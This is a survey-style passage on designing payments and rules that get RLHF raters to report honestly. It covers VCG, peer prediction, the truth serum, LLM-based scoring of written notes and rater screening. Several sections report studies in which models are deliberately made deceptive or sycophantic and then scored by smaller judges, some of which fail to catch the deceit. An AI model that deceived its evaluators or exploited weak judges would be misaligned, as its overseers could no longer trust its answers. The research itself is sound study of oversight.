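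With only two outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, so a rater who compares two outputs would have no reason to lie if the developer used her vote only to choose between them. But a reward model uses each comparison to help score outputs that nobody compared, so the theorem's result for three or more outcomes becomes relevant.

Payments offer a way out if people can put a money value on what they want. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the best-known version, the *VCG mechanism*. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss that her report causes everyone else:

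$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} v_j(x^*)$$

Here $v_j(x)$ is the value person $j$ reports for outcome $x$, and $x^*$ is the chosen outcome. Suppose three hospital departments share a model. Surgery would pay \$60 for detailed answers, while the emergency department would pay \$50 for brief ones and radiology \$30. Brief answers win by \$80 to \$60. Without the emergency department, detailed answers would have won by \$60 to \$30, so the emergency department pays the \$30 difference. By the same reasoning, radiology pays \$10. Surgery could win by claiming a value of \$90, but it would then owe \$80 for something worth \$60 to it.

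Under VCG, the departments don't need to share a prior or guess what the others will report, because honesty is best for each of them whatever the others do. This is a much stronger guarantee than most peer prediction mechanisms offer. But VCG gives a hired pharmacist no reason to look for drug interactions. If she won't use the model herself, she values both outcomes equally, so her honest report is zero even when she knows that one answer is dangerous.

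Sometimes the developer can avoid combining tastes. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) distinguishes preferences that a developer can personalise from judgements that must affect all users. If each user's choice of tone changes only her own model, she has no reason to lie about it. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a separate reward model for each person or for clusters of similar people, while using everyone's data to learn the features that these models share. A developer shouldn't personalise answers that don't depend on taste, such as whether two medicines interact.

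### When one person's information changes what others want

VCG assumes that each person knows what an outcome is worth to her. That assumption fails if only the pharmacy has noticed that brief answers leave out a warning, because the other departments would value detailed answers more if they knew about the omission.

Suppose the other departments together lose \$30 worth of time from reading detailed answers. If the pharmacy gains \$20 from detailed answers only because it likes detail, brief answers are better overall. Now suppose \$10 of that gain comes from liking detail and \$10 from avoiding a safety risk. Avoiding the risk is also worth \$50 to the other departments, so detailed answers are better overall.

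The pharmacy's own gain from detailed answers is \$20 whether or not there is a risk, so any payment that leads it to report a real risk makes it just as willing to invent one. The developer therefore can't get both cases right by changing what the pharmacy pays.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that when people's information has several dimensions and affects what others want, a truthful mechanism can choose the outcome with the highest total value only in exceptional cases. Such mechanisms are often possible when each person's information amounts to a single number.

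The proof assumes that each person's information is statistically independent of everyone else's. Peer prediction relies on that information being dependent, so it can still help if a second pharmacist may have noticed the same risk. The difficulty also doesn't arise with raters who have no stake in the result. The hardest raters to pay correctly are therefore those who want a particular result and know something that nobody else could confirm.

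### Raters who exaggerate

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) that raters can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel. Raters can therefore steer a reward model without reversing their choices.

Suppose a rater mildly prefers formal answers, so that under the Bradley–Terry model she chooses them in 70% of comparisons. Nine other raters are evenly divided. Formal answers then win 52% of all comparisons if she answers honestly, and 55% if she chooses the formal answer every time. Exaggerating makes her better off because the trained model gives formal answers more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that there is no best lie, because claiming a still stronger preference always benefits the rater slightly more.

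The proof assumes that a rater's liking for an output is a weighted sum of its features, that people use the model for the same kinds of prompts as in training, and that each rater has the same influence on every prompt. Under the same assumptions, standard training is strategyproof when every rater always picks the output she prefers, however slight the preference. Her choices then don't show how strong her preferences are, so she can't exaggerate them, and choosing the output she likes less only moves the model away from her taste.

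So if every rater exaggerated as much as possible, the model would end up the same as if each had always picked her favourite. The developer would still learn which output each rater prefers, but not how strongly. It also couldn't tell from the data alone whether a rater was exaggerating or had strong preferences.

When raters always pick their favourites, standard training has the same effect as a *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random for each prompt and gives the answer she would choose. Each rater does best by reporting honestly, because her report matters only when it decides the outcome. But a random dictatorship doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose nine raters each value emoji in answers at 1, while a tenth, whose screen reader reads every emoji aloud, values their absence at 20. The group is better off without emoji, by 20 to 9, but the random dictatorship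 uses them 90% of the time. VCG would remove the emoji and charge the tenth rater 9.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship can be an arbitrarily large share of the possible benefit. They also compared methods on people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and trolley dilemmas. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the benefit in these data, because they didn't contain the lopsided conflicts that make the loss so large. These calculations used recorded choices, so they measure the loss from the rule, not how people would behave under it.

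Kleine Buening and colleagues had earlier proved a more general limit. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method does $k$ times worse than the best possible policy in the worst case. They therefore aim for approximate strategyproofness instead, estimating each rater's preferences separately and combining them with a median. Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 words. The average is 230 words, and the last rater can raise it to 350 by asking for 1,000. The median is 200, and she can't raise it by asking for more. Their method approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, provided the data cover enough of the possible outputs.

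### Charging for exaggeration

Park and colleagues ask each rater for a probability distribution over the candidate answers instead of a single choice. This records strength of preference directly, but it makes exaggeration easier. If the developer averages the reports, a rater who wants the group's figure for formal answers to be 70% will state 100% to pull the average up. To prevent this, they attach a cost to each report, designed so that a rater does best to state her true opinion. They assume that she wants the combined opinion to be close to her own and also cares about the cost.

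*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers customers rather than hired raters. Several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its size and submits a reward model. The provider then maximises the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for drift from the original model, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

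For example, suppose two groups of equal size disagree about brief and detailed answers. Group A gives brief answers a reward of 0.7 and detailed ones 0.3, and group B does the reverse. The original model gives each kind half the time, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.5. If both groups report honestly, the fine-tuned model also gives each kind half the time, and A's average reward is 0.500. If A claims rewards of 1 and 0, the model gives brief answers 77% of the time. A's true average reward rises to 0.607, and B's falls to 0.393.

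Sun and colleagues prove that any group can gain by lying if it likes some outputs more than others and gives every output at least some reward. It only has to understate its reward for the output it likes least, and this works whatever the other groups report. Sun and colleagues also find that honesty is usually not the best strategy for groups that already give some output zero reward.

They then extend VCG to this objective. In the example, A pays the amount by which its report reduces B's reward net of the drift penalty. A pays 0.039 if it is honest and 0.222 if it exaggerates, which leaves it with 0.461 and 0.385 respectively. Sun and colleagues prove that such payments make honesty the best strategy whatever the other groups do, and that this still holds approximately when the provider measures preferences with some error. They also found profitable lies in experiments with real language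 models.

These charges suit groups that will use the model and already expect to pay for it, but they suit crowd workers less well. A developer could deduct the charges from wages, but it would have to know how much money the finished model is worth to the workers, and many probably don't care about it at all.

Dai and Fleisig doubt that strategyproofness matters much here, because there are very many possible outputs and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. They also cite research by Hardt and colleagues in which about 10% of the people supplying data had to act together to change a trained classifier substantially. That threshold is reassuring for a product with millions of users, but four people would meet it in a team of about 40, like InstructGPT's.

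### What peer payments do to minority tastes

Suppose raters all know that 30% of them prefer brief answers and 70% prefer detailed ones. Under output agreement, a rater who prefers brief answers earns an average of 30 cents per dollar offered if she says so and 70 cents if she claims to prefer detail. The newer agreement payments for comparisons and rankings give her the same incentive when she knows she is in the minority. Her preference is not an error, so the developer would be paying her to hide the preference it asked about.

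Subtracting chance agreement removes this penalty but adds no reward for honesty. If the 30% figure is the same for every prompt, two raters match equally often on shared and unrelated prompts. Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism then pays zero on average for any report, honest or not.

The Bayesian truth serum can do better, but only if raters are unsure how common their tastes are. Suppose the share who prefer brief answers is either 20% or 40%, and raters consider both equally likely. A rater who prefers brief answers can treat herself as a sample of one. Her own taste makes 40% more likely, so she forecasts 33%, while a rater who prefers detail forecasts 29%. With many honest raters, the information scores are:

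| Actual share preferring brief answers | Score for "brief" | Score for "detailed" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| 20% | −0.39 | +0.13 |

A rater who prefers brief answers gives the first row a probability of two thirds. Although she is in the minority in both rows, she expects 0.05 for answering honestly and −0.06 for conforming to the majority. A rater who prefers detail expects 0.01 for answering honestly and −0.10 for lying.

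If the developer publishes a survey showing that the share is 30%, everyone will forecast 30% and all information scores will be zero. If only the minority knows how small it is, its members can even lose money by answering honestly. For example, a rater who has learned that the true share is 20%, while the others remain unsure, expects −0.39 for admitting her taste and +0.13 for hiding it. Like the pharmacist, she knows more about her peers than the mechanism assumes.

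Even when the truth serum gets raters to report their tastes honestly, the developer shouldn't combine those reports with the surprisingly popular rule. If 40% of raters prefer brief answers but raters forecast 30% on average, the rule selects "brief" because it is more popular than forecast, although 60% of raters prefer detailed answers. The gap between the actual and forecast shares is evidence about who is right on a factual question, but for tastes it shows only that raters misjudged one another.

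### What the developer wants raters for

Before choosing a payment, the developer has to decide why a rater's judgement should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. Raters may act as an *extension* of the developer, judging outputs as it would if it had time. They may provide *evidence* about something the developer doesn't know. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. Evidence can concern either a fact or what a community thinks, and Coyne treats these differently:

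| Role | Example | Suitable raters | Is agreement a useful check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is the medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about a community | Is this phrase offensive? | A representative group, or people who know the community well | No |
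| Authority | Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | A random, representative group | No |

Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first row. Its developers wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The developer can check raters in this role by comparing a sample of their reports with its own judgements, so it doesn't need peer prediction.

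Peer prediction fits the second row best, though questions about a community can sometimes be answered without it. The developer can ask raters what share of people would find a phrase offensive, survey a representative sample, and use a proper scoring rule to pay raters for their forecasts. This turns a question of taste into a question of fact that the developer can check against the survey. When raters have the authority to decide, paying them for agreement would encourage them to represent one another's views instead of their own.

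Coyne warns that developers often combine these roles inconsistently. A developer that wants to learn community standards gets a distorted answer if it dismisses raters who disagree with its own views. Raters for InstructGPT had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions could have been clearer about whose standards of helpfulness and harm to apply. Coyne suggests that such ambiguity may explain some of the disagreement between raters. A company may also claim to defer to the public while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for harm than it is.

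Coyne considers a yes-or-no summary of the raters' reports usually enough for factual questions, because large groups of reasonably accurate people tend to be right. The five-of-ten case is an exception, because a majority vote would be tied and the raw share of 50% would understate the danger. If the developer can estimate how often raters miss flaws and raise false alarms, it should keep the individual reports and calculate a probability from them.

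### Separating a finding from a preference

A single comparison can contain both taste and information. Suppose three of the five objectors found a flaw and the other two only disliked the tone. The probability of a flaw is then 4%, because only three of the ten raters found one, but a developer who treats all five objections as evidence of a flaw would estimate it at 95%.

Coyne's main recommendation is to split the task into separate questions and handle each differently. For the drug answer, a developer could first ask whether the rater found a factual error, and then which answer she would prefer if both were accurate. It could use a peer payment for the first question and a flat fee for the second. Coyne cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which rating each aspect of an output separately led to better results than rating the output overall.

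A rater can still report a false error to mark down an answer whose tone she dislikes, but the peer payment makes this costly. With Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment scaled to cover 50 cents' worth of checking, a rater who found no flaw loses about 60 cents on average by inventing one. That is probably enough to deter someone with a mild dislike of emoji, but not someone who wants to promote a product.

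Separate questions also produce separate scores, so the developer has to decide how much accuracy matters relative to style. Coyne points out that a single overall rating only hides this decision. The developer again has to choose whether to set the weights by its own judgement, seek evidence or let representatives of the public decide.

Developers can also show raters the missing fact and ask them again. In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred a polished answer that overlooked a drug interaction. Suppose the developer shows them the pharmacist's note about the interaction, and support for the polished answer falls to 15%. The change suggests most of its supporters had lacked this information. Those who still prefer it may care more about style, or they may not believe the note.

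The method has two weaknesses. Raters may defer to any confident note, even a wrong one, so the developer needs to verify the note or test how easily raters follow false ones. Also, once everyone has read the same note, their second answers are not independent evidence that the interaction exists. The developer should therefore collect factual reports before showing the note and use the second round only to learn what informed raters prefer.

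### Answers without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A *measurement artefact* comes from a confusing task or a misreading. Reward modelling normally treats responses as the fourth type, a *genuine preference*.

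In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on many language models, some raters judged similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The same rater's scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help.

In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) differed by at least 15 points. That figure overstates the inconsistency, because in four of the seven prompt pairs, the two prompts differed in meaning. For the three prompt pairs that meant the same thing, ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

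Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which a rater had scored an identical prompt and response inconsistently. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artefacts and only one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. The sample included only inconsistent responses, so it does not show how common non-attitudes are among all responses. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether an exchange gave people anything to have an opinion about.

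The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency was not just random noise. This difference helps explain why removing inconsistent raters changed so many majority verdicts. But part of the link between consistency and severity may be mechanical, because a rater who gives nearly every prompt 100 will look consistent even if she hardly reads them. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore favour severe raters over careful ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve reward models.

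They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the results, because inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the type of content. Personal characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by screening out certain kinds of people.

Peer payments can make non-attitudes harder to recognise. If other raters choose responses by length, a rater with no opinion earns more by doing the same than by guessing, so her answers become consistent but uninformative. For questions of taste, a "no preference" option with the same flat fee would let her answer honestly. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know".

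Repeating a small sample of questions would help a developer find unstable answers at low cost. Repetition wouldn't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since both may answer consistently. The meaning of a changed answer also depends on the question. A rater who changes her mind about tone within a few minutes probably has a weak preference, but one who changes her mind about a drug interaction may have looked it up, in which case her second report is worth more than her first.

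## 2024 to 2026: written reports, and language models as scorers and test subjects

A rater who ticks "flaw" doesn't tell the developer which flaw she found, and a choice between two outputs conveys even less. If she writes "this leaves out the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin", the developer knows what she noticed and can look it up. But the payments discussed so far can't score written reports like this one, because nobody can list everything another rater might write. Correlated agreement needs a table with a row for each possible report, and the truth serum needs a forecast of each.

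### Paying for what a note predicts

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses Miller and colleagues' original payment rule, which scores a rater's report by how well it predicts a peer's report. The paper makes that prediction with a language model instead of a known prior, because language models already estimate how likely one text is to follow another.

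Suppose Anna and Ben each write a note about the same drug answer. To score Anna's note, the developer takes four steps:

1. It has a language model rewrite both notes in a standard format, which removes differences of style.
2. It puts Anna's note into a prompt that asks for a second rater's note on the same answer.
3. It runs Ben's note through the model and records the probability of each word, given Anna's note and Ben's earlier words.
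4. It multiplies these probabilities and pays Anna according to the logarithm of the result.

If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two notes, Anna's score is $\log \Pr_{\text{LM}}(x_B \mid x_A)$. She can't influence how likely Ben's note was to begin with, so subtracting that baseline leaves her incentives unchanged:

$$\text{gain} = \log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{LM}}(x_B \mid x_A) - \log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{LM}}(x_B)$$

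For example, suppose Ben writes that the answer omits the bleeding risk. If the model gives his note a probability of 2% by itself and 40% after Anna's note about the same omission, her gain is $\ln(0.40/0.02) = 3.00$. (Probabilities of whole notes are far smaller in practice, but only the ratio matters.)

Users can't see the word probabilities of many commercial models. For these, Lu and colleagues have the model split Ben's note into separate judgements and rate how strongly Anna's note contradicts or supports each one, from −3 to 3. The sum of the ratings is a rough substitute for the gain.

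### Making shallow remarks worthless

Anna could skip the check and write "this answer is about taking ibuprofen with warfarin". That would also make Ben's remark more likely, say 10%, and earn her something for no work. A second version of the payment therefore adds a cheap summary to the prompt. For a research paper this is the abstract, and for the drug answer it could be one neutral sentence about its subject. If the summary alone already raises the probability of Ben's remark to 10%, the gains are:

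| Anna's note | Gain without the summary | Gain with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats the subject | 1.61 | 0 |
| Names the missing warning | 3.00 | 1.39 |

The useful note scores 1.39 higher than the shallow one in both columns, but with the summary the shallow note scores no higher than an empty one. The developer can remove other low-effort features, such as length, in the same way if it thinks of them.

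### How accurate the estimates must be

The guarantee requires the model's forecasts to be close to the true probabilities. For every note $x_A$ that a rater might honestly write,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\Pr(\cdot \mid x_A)\,\big\|\,\Pr\nolimits_{\text{LM}}(\cdot \mid x_A)\big) \le \epsilon$$

and the raters must know this. If Ben is careful and honest, Anna can then gain at most $\epsilon$ by distorting what she found. If she doesn't look at the answer at all, she loses at least the mutual information between their honest notes, minus $\epsilon$.

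That margin can be small. In the original drug example, where raters report only "flaw" or "none", the mutual information is 0.050. A model that forecasts 35% where the truth is 48% has an $\epsilon$ of at least 0.037, which leaves 0.013. If the developer pays \$10 per point to cover 50 cents' worth of checking, the guaranteed reward for checking drops to 13 cents. Paying more per point would restore the reward, but would also increase what a rater could gain by distorting her note. Written notes have much more mutual information than these one-word reports, but their probabilities are harder to estimate.

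A written note helps the pharmacist who finds an obscure interaction. If she only ticks "flaw", the mechanism forecasts that 48% of her peers will do the same, although she expects 10%, and her expected score is −0.66. If she adds a note showing that the flaw is obscure, and the language model therefore forecasts 10%, her expected score is −0.33. Hiding the flaw would also give her −0.33, so honesty no longer lowers her score, but she gains almost nothing for her expertise unless her peer is another pharmacist.

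The guarantee also assumes that peers are honest. If every rater writes the same stock sentence, each note predicts the next almost perfectly and everyone earns close to the maximum. Comparing Ben's note with notes on unrelated answers, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do for ticks, would remove that reward.

### Tests on reviews of papers and restaurants

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* tested its scoring method on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. The researchers scored a review against another of the same paper or restaurant. To make the review worse, they replaced it with a review of something else, deleted every other sentence, or deleted every other judgement, and then scored the result. The average score fell in every test, although the version of the method based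 on word probabilities did poorly at detecting deleted judgements in Yelp reviews.

They also replaced human reviews of papers with reviews by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they assumed to be worse. The table shows how far the score fell on average, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last two columns estimate how often the human review won an individual comparison, assuming that the differences follow a normal distribution:

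| Replacement | Fall without the abstract | Fall with the abstract | Human wins without it | Human wins with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 (19.3) | 9.2 (14.2) | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 (20.5) | 5.4 (14.7) | 56% | 64% |

Adding the abstract helped most against GPT-4, whose reviews presumably repeated much of it. But single scores are still noisy, so the developer would need about 20 reviews with the abstract, or about 135 without it, to be 95% sure that a human reviewer's total score exceeds GPT-4's.

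Nobody was paid in these experiments. Lu and colleagues leave more sophisticated manipulation to later work. They chose reviews from 2020 because few reviewers used language models then. The models they tested date from 2023, so the results don't show how a review from a current model would score.

### Can a rewrite raise the score?

A rater might ask a chatbot to polish her note. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) tested how such polishing affects GEM, a score for text that averages the gain defined above over many tasks. The researchers intended GEM for comparing language models, but it could also be used to pay raters. Having GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 rephrase the reviews did not significantly raise their GEM scores, and neither did adding meaningless sentences. Both changes raised the grades GPT-4o gave when it was simply asked to grade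 the reviews.

GEM's resistance to rewrites fits the theory, because a rewrite made without further knowledge of the task can't raise the mutual information between a note and a peer's note. But GEM estimates the mutual information with a language model, and a rewrite could still raise that estimate, so the resistance has to be tested.

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran broader tests on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Their manipulations included rephrasing, padding, and hedging or exaggerating every claim. Scores from language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings, but the manipulations could inflate them. Scores based on mutual information were much harder to inflate. The most robust one splits texts into statements before comparing them. A score passed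 a test if the manipulation produced no statistically significant increase, so a score that passed may still have risen slightly.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) computes such a score without access to word probabilities. It uses a language model to classify two texts as coming from the same source or different ones. If the "same" label is more common for pairs that share a source than for pairs that don't, the texts share information. The difference between the two rates plays the same role as Dasgupta and Ghosh's agreement minus chance agreement.

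Other researchers score a written report against a correct reference text. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) uses a language model to turn the report into answers to specific questions, then applies a proper scoring rule. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts such rules to match human scores more closely while keeping honest reporting optimal. A developer could use these methods where a specialist has already written a reliable assessment, but not where only the rater knows the answer.

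The protection against rewriting doesn't apply when a chatbot reads the drug answer itself. The chatbot may contribute a real finding, which the payment should reward. But if Anna and Ben both submit the same chatbot's critique, their notes will match closely even if the critique is wrong. The developer could add that chatbot's critique to the prompt alongside the summary, so that raters earn only for what they add to it. This extends Lu and colleagues' use of the summary, but they didn't test it, and it works only if the developer correctly guesses which chatbot the raters use.

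### Training models to answer truthfully

Researchers have also used these payments to train and evaluate language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026), several models answer the same question. A separate, usually smaller model estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer was shown receives the increase in probability as its score. This is Lu and colleagues' payment with models in place of the raters.

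For the training experiment, the researchers first made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the standard model, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a pool of about 37,000. A model with 135 million parameters scored the responses without using the correct answers. The researchers used 120,000 pairs of responses to train the less truthful model to prefer high-scoring ones over low-scoring ones, which recovered most of its lost accuracy. The same training worked less well when a model judged the responses directly, even one with 7 billion parameters.

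The researchers also measured how well the scores separated honest answers from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and worked even when the gap was a hundredfold. According to the paper, a large scorer can often work out the answer alone, so it learns little from another model's answer. A small scorer depends on that answer, so its forecasts change greatly depending on whether the answer is honest or deceptive.

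Individual results varied more than this trend suggests. Across 36 pairings of scorer and answering model, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions, and the 81% came from a scorer larger than the model it scored. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 for a scorer with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion, compared with 0.24 for a 7-billion-parameter judge. By subject category, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

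Like the payments for people, the method rewards whatever helps predict the other answers. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored four participants, deceptive models outscored honest ones if at least two of the four were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter scorer resisted this better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Honest raters could face a similar problem if they are far outnumbered by raters who copy the same wrong critique.

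### A truth serum against sycophancy

A language model is *sycophantic* if it changes its answer to agree with the user. Human raters can cause this by preferring agreeable answers. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (August 2026) tried to reverse it in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* by training models with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate forecasts and answers that are more common than the group predicted.

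Researchers gave SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, true-or-false questions together with a user's opinion. For each question they sampled 64 responses, each with an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would answer "true". They scored the responses against one another and used reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The forecasts were about people, but the researchers scored them against the model's 64 responses, assuming that people's answers would be similar to the model's.

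Suppose the user wrongly insists that a true statement is false, and 40 of the 64 responses are still "true". If the forecast in every response is an even split, "true" gets an information score of $\ln(0.625/0.5) = 0.22$ and "false" gets −0.29. If every forecast is instead that only 25% of responses will be "false", giving in to the user is more common than predicted, so "false" gets 0.41 and "true" gets −0.18. The reward for accurate forecasts has to correct such predictions before the information score can favour honesty.

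The share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4% on 100 test questions. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user gave an opinion and fell by two percentage points when the user didn't. A reward based on the correct answers reduced sycophancy about as much. When the researchers removed the reward for forecasts, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

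Other results are harder to explain. Rewarding only the forecasts also reduced sycophancy, by 14 percentage points, although the forecast score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. The robust truth serum increased sycophancy by 11 points despite its guarantee for small groups. Peer Truth Serum, which has weaker guarantees and gives larger rewards for matching on rarer answers, reduced it by 15 points. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that these larger rewards caused the improvement. They acknowledge that the robust version may have failed only because it scores each response against two others instead of all 64, which makes the reward noisier.

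The improvement didn't carry over reliably to other models. On the same questions with an ordinary prompt, sycophancy rose slightly in three of the four other models, though one had started at only 10%. It fell by 9 points in the fourth, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which stage of that model's training to keep. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions for more turns on average, and the increase was statistically significant for three.

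The researchers ran each experiment once. Fine-tuning on examples with correct answers reduced SmolLM3's sycophancy to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation the truth serum used, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce. The truth serum also rewards a model for reporting its existing beliefs, so the training would not correct mistaken ones.

### How paid raters differ from models

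The design of the sycophancy experiment met two of the truth serum's hardest requirements, many respondents and a shared prior. Each question had 64 respondents, all sampled from one model with one prompt, so Mytsyk and colleagues could plausibly treat them as sharing a prior. A developer may have only three raters per drug answer, with quite different priors.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* offers a theorem for people with different priors. Honesty is approximately the best strategy if the participants and the scorers are numerous and diverse enough. The theorem is reassuring in principle, but the numbers it guarantees are large. It is enough to have $N$ participants and $N$ scorers, where

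$$N = 16K \log\!\big(K + |\mathcal{A}|/\delta\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad K = (I_0 + L_0)/\epsilon$$

Here $I_0$ limits how strongly two answers can be related, $L_0$ limits how far priors can differ, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. With probability $1-\delta$, nobody can then gain more than $\epsilon$ by lying. In the drug example, $I_0+L_0$ is about 2 if raters' estimates of how often peers report a flaw differ by up to a factor of three. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, which is a fifth of what a rater gains by checking, the formula gives about 17,500 participants and as many scorers. Smaller groups may work, as they did in the experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

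Models also respond to scores differently than human raters do. One pass through the 800 training questions in the sycophancy study produced more than 50,000 scored responses, and the training algorithm adjusted the model after each group of 64. This makes such experiments useful for finding weaknesses in a payment scheme, such as the collapse into a single answer, before people find them. But they can't show whether a rater would understand or trust the scheme. A rater sees far fewer scores and can discuss the scheme with colleagues, which neither study allowed the models to do.

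In neither study did honest reporting take extra effort. A model generates its sixty-fourth response by the same process as its first, but a human rater may be tired by her sixty-fourth answer about a drug and stop looking things up. The experiments therefore test whether a payment can get models to report what they already know, but not whether it would get a tired pharmacist to check another dose.

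## How developers check raters and train on their reports

Developers already have simpler ways to catch tired or careless raters. They test applicants, measure how often raters agree with one another, and include questions whose answers they already know. These checks don't need a prior or a forecast, but each compares a rater's judgement with what the developer or other raters already believe, so a rater can fail because she knows more than they do.

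### Hiring people who agree with the developer

Ouyang and colleagues applied the 75% cutoff for InstructGPT's raters by marking sensitive content in a set of prompts and outputs, ranking other outputs by quality, and measuring how often each applicant's answers matched their own. Coyne notes that a developer can freely overrule raters hired to judge as the developer would, but would be irrational to ignore raters who supply evidence about a fact.

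Suppose a developer uses the same kind of test to hire raters for answers about drugs, and the developer's labels are wrong in 10% of the test comparisons because it overlooked a drug interaction. A generalist who makes the same mistakes agrees with the developer 80% of the time and passes. A pharmacist agrees just as often on the other comparisons but never on those 10%, so she scores 72% and fails. To pass, she would have to guess which mistakes the developer made and repeat some of them.

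*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists agreement with experts as one of two standard criteria for screening raters. A test written by pharmacists would select for pharmaceutical knowledge, but only knowledge that its writers have. A developer could also ask applicants to explain any disagreements with its labels, then recheck those labels. If a pharmacist was marked wrong but turned out to be right, the developer would correct the test.

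### Agreement between raters

The other standard criterion is agreement among raters. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), researchers sometimes select the best performers, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters".

Raw agreement is a poor measure when one answer is much more common than the other. In the original drug example, raters find a flaw 22% of the time. A rater who always answers "none" agrees with an honest peer more often than another honest rater does:

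| Rater | Agreement with an honest peer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest rater | 77.2% | 0.34 |
| Always answers "none" | 78.0% | 0 |
| Pharmacist who also finds obscure flaws in 5% of answers | 73.6% | 0.28 |

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $C$ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

For honest raters, kappa's numerator is 0.115, which is also their average payment under Dasgupta and Ghosh's mechanism. A developer that rehires raters by kappa is therefore close to running peer prediction, with the next contract as the payment. Kappa identifies the lazy rater, but it gives the pharmacist a lower score than an ordinary rater because her peers flag the obscure flaws no more often than they flag sound answers.

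Raters can also agree because they share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They describe how to test this hypothesis but present no data. If they are right, checking raters for agreement would not remove the shift. Correlated errors also make a group less informative than the same number of independent raters. If the errors of every pair among ten raters have a correlation of 0.2, the group's average is only as precise as that of 3.6 independent raters.

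*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early project that ran into both problems. The researchers gave their vendor, Scale AI, instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and low agreement complicated the vendor's quality control. They also warned against using the same raters to train and evaluate a model. When the same raters do both, a good result shows that the model satisfies them but doesn't show whether they noticed what matters.

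### What developers disclose about payment

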